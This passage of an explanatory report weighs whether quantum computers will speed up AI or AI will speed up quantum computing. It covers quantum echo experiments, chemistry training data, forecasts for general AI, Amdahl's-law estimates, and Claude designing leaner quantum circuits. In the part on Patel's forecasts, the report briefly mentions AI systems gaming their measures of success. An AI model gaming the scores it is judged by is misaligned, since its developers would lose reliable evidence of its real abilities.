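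Danaci and colleagues simulated circuits of up to 22 qubits and extrapolated to 30 or 40. They did not run the task on a quantum computer, though the study's title could suggest that they did. They chose the task because theorists had already proved an advantage for it, and they describe it as contrived. Preparing the random-looking states in a laboratory would also be difficult.

The 2025 proof that quantum computers can learn to generate data that classical computers can't came with an experiment. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton, Eassa and colleagues designed quantum models that a computer can learn piece by piece, so training avoids barren plateaus. They trained the models and generated data with them on a 68-qubit superconducting chip. This is the most important known exception to the pattern that Cerezo and colleagues found, because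 the models take in and produce ordinary bits. But the patterns the models learned came from quantum circuits. Tomašev and colleagues, who include Google researchers with a stake in the result, say that a substantial gap to practical applications remains and that nobody knows whether any natural data set has such patterns.

### Google's measurements of quantum echoes

Google has also used its Willow chip to measure out-of-time-order correlators, which show how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the system would return to its starting state, so any difference from that state shows how far the disturbance has spread.

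In *Observation of constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodicity*, Google's quantum team (2025) measured a more complicated version, with two round trips, on 65 qubits. The measurement took about two hours, and the team estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need 3.2 years for the same calculation, about 13,000 times as long. Another quantum computer could check the answer, which isn't true of many earlier demonstrations of quantum advantage. The 3.2-year estimate assumes the best classical method the team knew, so a better one could reduce the gap.

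The echoes could help chemists work out the shapes of molecules. Atomic nuclei with spin influence one another by an amount that depends on the distance between them, and a nuclear magnetic resonance machine can produce echoes from them. In *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes*, Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues (2025) measured such echoes in two organic molecules, with 15 and 28 atoms. They then simulated the echoes on Willow for various possible shapes and looked for the best match to the measurements. From this they estimated a distance between hydrogen atoms in the smaller molecule and the angle between two rings in the larger one. The estimates were about as accurate as independent measurements.

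The 13,000-fold speedup was on a problem with no immediate use, and it doesn't apply to the useful work on molecules. The two molecules have eight and 14 hydrogen nuclei, few enough for an ordinary computer to simulate. Achieving a speedup in this work would require larger molecules and more accurate circuits.

### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Tomašev and colleagues suspect that quantum computers may first have a real effect on AI by supplying training data, one of the benefits Spiropulu and Neven expect. A classical AI model would learn from a quantum computer's calculations about molecules or materials, then make predictions for similar cases in a fraction of the time. Because a molecule takes very little data to describe, this approach avoids the slow step of loading huge data sets into a quantum computer.

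Theory partly supports the idea. Researchers have proved that fairly simple classical models trained on data from a quantum computer can predict some properties of quantum systems, even where direct classical simulation appears infeasible. Other problems, such as factoring, probably remain hard even with such data. The task that Danaci and colleagues studied also shows that a stored record of measurements can lose the information needed to answer a later question.

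AI on classical computers already does much of this chemistry. Levine and colleagues (2025) at Meta and other institutions published *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, with more than 100 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations use density functional theory, a standard method that approximates the interactions between electrons. Models trained on them can predict energies and forces thousands of times faster than the original method, but they inherit its errors.

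Researchers are also reducing those errors with classical methods. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) trained a neural network on accurate results from slower classical calculations to improve the approximation itself. They reached the precision chemists usually want for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. Other researchers train neural networks to represent the quantum state of many electrons directly. This needs no outside data, but Tomašev and colleagues report that it is still very difficult for large systems with strongly interacting electrons.

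Those systems are the best remaining opportunity for quantum computers, because accurate classical data on them is scarce. They include metal clusters in enzymes, some catalysts and many magnetic or superconducting materials. *Mind the gaps* (2025) also describes the physics of many interacting particles as particularly well suited to quantum machine learning.

A quantum computer would produce this data slowly. A machine with over three million physical qubits would need an estimated 2.7 hours to calculate one energy of the enzyme cluster FeMoco, so it could calculate about 3,200 a year. At that rate, matching the number of calculations in OMol25 would take roughly 31,000 years. Developers might need far fewer, because they can train a model on approximate data that is easier to produce, then correct it with a small number of accurate results. Calculations on smaller systems would also take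 less time. Developers would still have to choose the calculations carefully.

### From a better molecular model to better AI

A more accurate chemistry model would make an AI system better at chemistry, particularly if the system could call on it as a tool. To speed up AI research in general, its predictions would have to lead to something like better chips or cheaper energy. That takes at least seven steps:

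1. A quantum computer produces accurate data on enough relevant materials.
2. A model trained on the data identifies a useful material that classical methods would have missed.
3. Chemists manage to make the material, and it behaves as predicted.
4. Engineers turn it into a working device, such as a transistor, a memory cell or a solar panel.
5. Manufacturers produce the device reliably at a competitive price.
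6. AI companies install enough of it to increase their computing power noticeably.
7. The extra computing power leads to better AI.

The quantum computer helps directly with the first two steps. The others depend on lab work, manufacturing and construction, which often take years even when the science is settled. For instance, Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulating layer in 2007, after about a decade of research on such materials. A better simulation might have shortened the search for the right compound, but engineers would still have had to fit the material into a manufacturing process with hundreds of other steps.

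Quantum simulation could affect quantum computers themselves sooner. Tomašev and colleagues mention tiny defects in superconducting chips that cause errors. Physicists still dispute the origin of these defects. Understanding them could lead to better qubits, and error correction magnifies even small improvements in hardware. Better qubits would make later quantum computers more useful, but any benefit to AI would require this extra step first.

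Classical AI can also search for better chip materials and energy sources, and it can start now. Quantum data would speed the path to general AI only to the extent that it leads to discoveries researchers wouldn't have made by the same date with classical AI and ordinary experiments.

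## Which is likely to come first

The first useful fault-tolerant quantum computers may well arrive before general AI, especially if general AI takes until 2040 or later. A quantum computer that speeds up the training of general AI is much less likely to arrive in time, because nobody knows of a suitable algorithm. AI already helps researchers design quantum computers and their programs, so it may speed up quantum computing more than quantum computing speeds up AI.

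### Forecasts for general AI

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews leading AI researchers, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*).

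In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that today's AI systems are worse than humans at almost everything. He expects fast progress because AI research, like mathematics, has clear measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. An AI system can try many ideas and keep the ones that improve the score, and a better learning method usually helps with many tasks. One critic objected that most of the work is finding measures that a system can't game. In reply, Patel suggested measures such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be harder to game, but each covers only part of what an expert does.

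Two researchers he interviewed together disagree about the dates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation may include physical work, so his date for general AI could be somewhat earlier.

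According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems will soon automate AI research and use existing chips far more efficiently, which would produce still better automated researchers. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this loop would run for long. If Kokotajlo is right, AI needs no new kind of hardware, and there is no time to develop one. Hardware matters more if Erdil is right, and there is more time to develop it. Quantum computers therefore have a realistic chance of contributing only if progress is slow.

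AI researchers as a group have given later dates. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When asked about automating every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116. These forecasts are a weak guide because they change so much with the wording of the question and from one year to the next. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023, so the same researchers would probably give earlier dates now.

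### If general AI arrives by 2030

Several companies plan machines with 100 to a few hundred logical qubits for 2028 or 2029. Even if they deliver on time, researchers would have only a year or two to use them before the end of 2030. The machines could simulate simple models of materials, but most would be too small for FeMoco, the standard chemistry benchmark. A material discovered in 2029 would also come too late to improve the chips that train general AI in 2030. IonQ plans tens of thousands of logical qubits by 2030, but researchers would still lack a quantum algorithm for training AI. In this scenario, quantum computers would contribute almost nothing to the arrival of general AI.

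Gartner (2026) predicted in August that no enterprise will run AI workloads at scale on quantum hardware by 2028. It expects fault-tolerant quantum computing to remain at the research stage for AI through 2030, with too few logical qubits to run complete AI algorithms economically. Gartner counts only methods whose claimed advantage requires quantum hardware, which excludes "quantum-inspired" programs that run on ordinary chips and pilot projects in which a small quantum circuit assists a classical model. Its analyst Chirag Dekate says vendors who advertise "quantum AI" usually mean one of these two excluded types.

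Gartner's prediction covers only commercial use, so it would still hold if a laboratory used a quantum computer in 2028 to produce chemistry data for an AI model. It is also compatible with Forrester's forecast of practical business uses by 2030, because those uses needn't involve AI.

### If general AI arrives around 2040

If Erdil's date is right, researchers would have about ten years with fault-tolerant machines before then. IBM plans one with 2,000 logical qubits for 2033 or later, and DARPA thinks that by 2033 at least one company will probably have a machine worth more than it costs.

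Chemistry data is the most concrete benefit. Ten machines that each calculated one energy of FeMoco every 2.7 hours would produce about 160,000 results in five years. That is a tiny fraction of the OMol25 dataset, but it could be enough to correct a model's worst errors.

It is harder to predict whether quantum computers would lead to better chip materials before general AI arrives. If a new material took about a decade to reach the market, as Intel's hafnium-based insulator did, one that a quantum computer identified in 2033 would arrive around 2043.

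Researchers could also use these machines to test quantum learning methods that are too large to simulate. Much of classical machine learning came from experiments that worked before anyone could explain why, so nobody can rule out a similar surprise. But any new method would still have to deal with slow data loading.

### How much a quantum speedup would be worth

Any quantum gain would add to progress that is already fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a sixth each year.

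At that rate, a speedup of S equals log S / log 6 years of ordinary progress. A tenfold speedup across all of training would equal about 1.3 years, and a hundredfold speedup about 2.6 years. Either would be valuable to a company in a close race, but it would be a one-time gain, while ordinary progress continues. Three more years at the present rate would make classical training 216 times more efficient, before most of the planned fault-tolerant machines have done much work.

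The known quantum speedups also apply to particular steps, not to the whole of training. Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time this part takes, and s is its speedup. If a quantum computer made a tenth of the work ten times faster, the whole job would take 91% as long as before. The table shows how much ordinary progress, at the sixfold rate, would equal such gains.

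| Share of training that speeds up | Tenfold speedup of that share | Hundredfold speedup of that share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 15 months | 31 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 4 months | under 5 months |
| 10% | 19 days | 21 days |

Even an infinitely fast quantum computer would speed progress by only about three weeks if it handled a tenth of the work. The table also leaves out the time needed to move data between quantum and classical computers.

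Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, is only part of the model's training. Kaplan compared how well successive models predict text with their scores on an index of abilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding after pretraining. A quantum method for pretraining wouldn't speed up that practice.

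Some progress in pretraining has little to do with faster computation. Patel describes a study he funded that compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs. The main advances were in filtering text and generating artificial training text, and quantum computers have no known advantage at either task.

A quantum computer would need an extraordinary algorithm to speed up all of training. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Kaplan. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> multiplications. The future quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined could do about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> multiplications in a year, so to finish the run within a year it would need an algorithm that uses about 150 trillion times fewer.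 Spiropulu and Neven estimate a saving close to that size for very wide networks, but only for an idealised network with a quantum memory that adds little overhead.

A quantum speedup would be worth even less time if AI accelerated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reported that AI is doubling Anthropic's research speed, according to Bloggingheads.tv (2026). If algorithms also improved twice as fast, a tenfold quantum speedup would be worth about eight months instead of 15. Algorithms might not improve twice as fast, though, because testing new ones also takes chips.

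### What AI has done for quantum computing

AI's contributions to quantum computing are easier to measure. The most mature is decoding. Google reported in 2024 that AlphaQubit made about 6% fewer mistakes than an accurate but very slow decoder and about 30% fewer than a fast one. Tomašev and colleagues report that its successor, AlphaQubit 2, handles larger codes and can process a cycle of checks in less than a microsecond, which is fast enough for superconducting machines.

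Better decoders also widen the choice of codes. Designers often consider only codes that already have a fast, accurate decoder. A neural network can learn to decode an unfamiliar code from examples, so designers can also try codes that need fewer physical qubits.

AI also helps calibrate quantum hardware, as Google's learning program did on Willow. Small reductions in physical error rates produce much larger reductions in the logical error rates of big codes. By the usual scaling rule, cutting physical errors by 10% would cut the logical error rate of a distance-25 surface code by about 75%.

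Researchers have begun to use AI to search for the codes themselves. Tomašev and colleagues report, for example, that Cain and colleagues, who designed the 13,255-qubit machine for breaking RSA-2048, searched for codes with AI agents. AI could also design chips and codes together, for instance by deciding where a chip most needs long-range connections. That work is at an earlier stage, and Tomašev and colleagues mostly describe what it might achieve.

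The largest reported gains of 2026 are in quantum programs. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 plain-language descriptions of eight building blocks for quantum algorithms. Claude wrote each design as a Python program. A separate program checked whether the design worked and multiplied its number of qubits by its number of gates to get a score, which Claude used to improve its next attempt. For seven of the eight building blocks, Claude found circuits with fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones.

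Combined resource use fell by a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry routine and by more than 9,100 for a decoder used in decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. The number of qubits needed for the decoder fell from about 190,000 to 2,395. The largest saving was in DQI, an optimisation method with few known applications.

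The eighth task was modular inversion, the most resource-intensive step in quantum attacks on elliptic-curve encryption. A quantum computer can't simply discard intermediate results, so a program that chooses between branches normally must store a record of every choice. After 53 hours, Claude found a way to work out the earlier choices from the numbers themselves. One resulting design uses 12% more qubits than the previous circuit with the fewest qubits, but 17 times fewer gates. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that this isn't a general 17-fold speedup, because other earlier designs had already used fewer gates with many more qubits.

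Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) concludes that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner than people expected. Anthropic has an interest in advertising Claude's abilities, and one of the researchers also works for the hardware maker QuEra. Nobody has yet run the circuits on a quantum computer, and the automatic checks tested only samples of inputs. Some designs save qubits by accepting rare failures. For example, one DQI decoder reserves 19 temporary qubits instead of 665 but fails on about one input in ten thousand.

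These savings apply to parts of programs, so Amdahl's law limits them too. They can still matter a great deal, because a few building blocks use most of the resources in many quantum algorithms. Progress was also fast before AI. By Anthropic's count, researchers reduced the Toffoli gates needed to simulate FeMoco from about 50 trillion in 2017 to 340 million over eight years, an average factor of 4.4 a year. Claude's gain on the chemistry routine roughly equals one year of that progress, although it covers only one routine and counts qubits as well as gates.

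### Whether AI could bring quantum computers forward

Better error-correcting codes and algorithms reduce the size of the machine a task needs, so they can make the task possible sooner without any change in the hardware. If the largest machines doubled their physical qubits every two years, halving the number of qubits needed would bring the date forward by two years, and a tenfold reduction would bring it forward by almost seven.

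AI can do less to shorten the physical work. Engineers still have to make chips, install lasers and refrigerators, and find out why devices fail. Suppose a useful machine would arrive at the end of 2033 without AI's help, and half of the seven years until then would be spent on building and testing. Even if AI finished all the theory and design instantly, the machine would not arrive until mid-2030. AI that could run laboratories might shorten the wait further, but factories and suppliers would still limit the pace.

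AI could also help find useful applications for quantum computers. Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy quantum algorithms with a known advantage in scaling, and a recent XPRIZE competition for useful ones drew 320 entries. But according to Tomašev and colleagues, researchers have worked out very few applications in full detail. Matching an algorithm to a problem well requires expert knowledge of both quantum algorithms and the problem's field, which few people have. An AI system that knew both could search for matches much more widely. This might matter as much as better hardware, because a machine without valuable problems to solve would fail DARPA's test however well it worked.

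If general AI arrives by 2030, AI systems will probably do much of the remaining research on quantum computers, so AI will contribute more to quantum computing than quantum computing does to AI. If it arrives around 2040, each could speed up the other, but AI would still have the more direct effect. A decoder improved with AI can help a quantum computer as soon as engineers install it, while a quantum computer's results would have to pass through a chemistry model, a laboratory and a factory before they gave AI companies better chips.

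AI could also reduce the need for quantum computers. It is improving the classical methods they have to beat, particularly for simulating molecules, and it can reveal limits on quantum speedups. In November 2026, AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It implies that if a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long list of random bits, a classical computer can answer it for most such lists with at most polynomially more lookups. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that most experts already doubted larger speedups existed and that the proof doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers. A new classical algorithm for simulating molecules like FeMoco would matter more, because it could remove one of the main reasons to build quantum computers.
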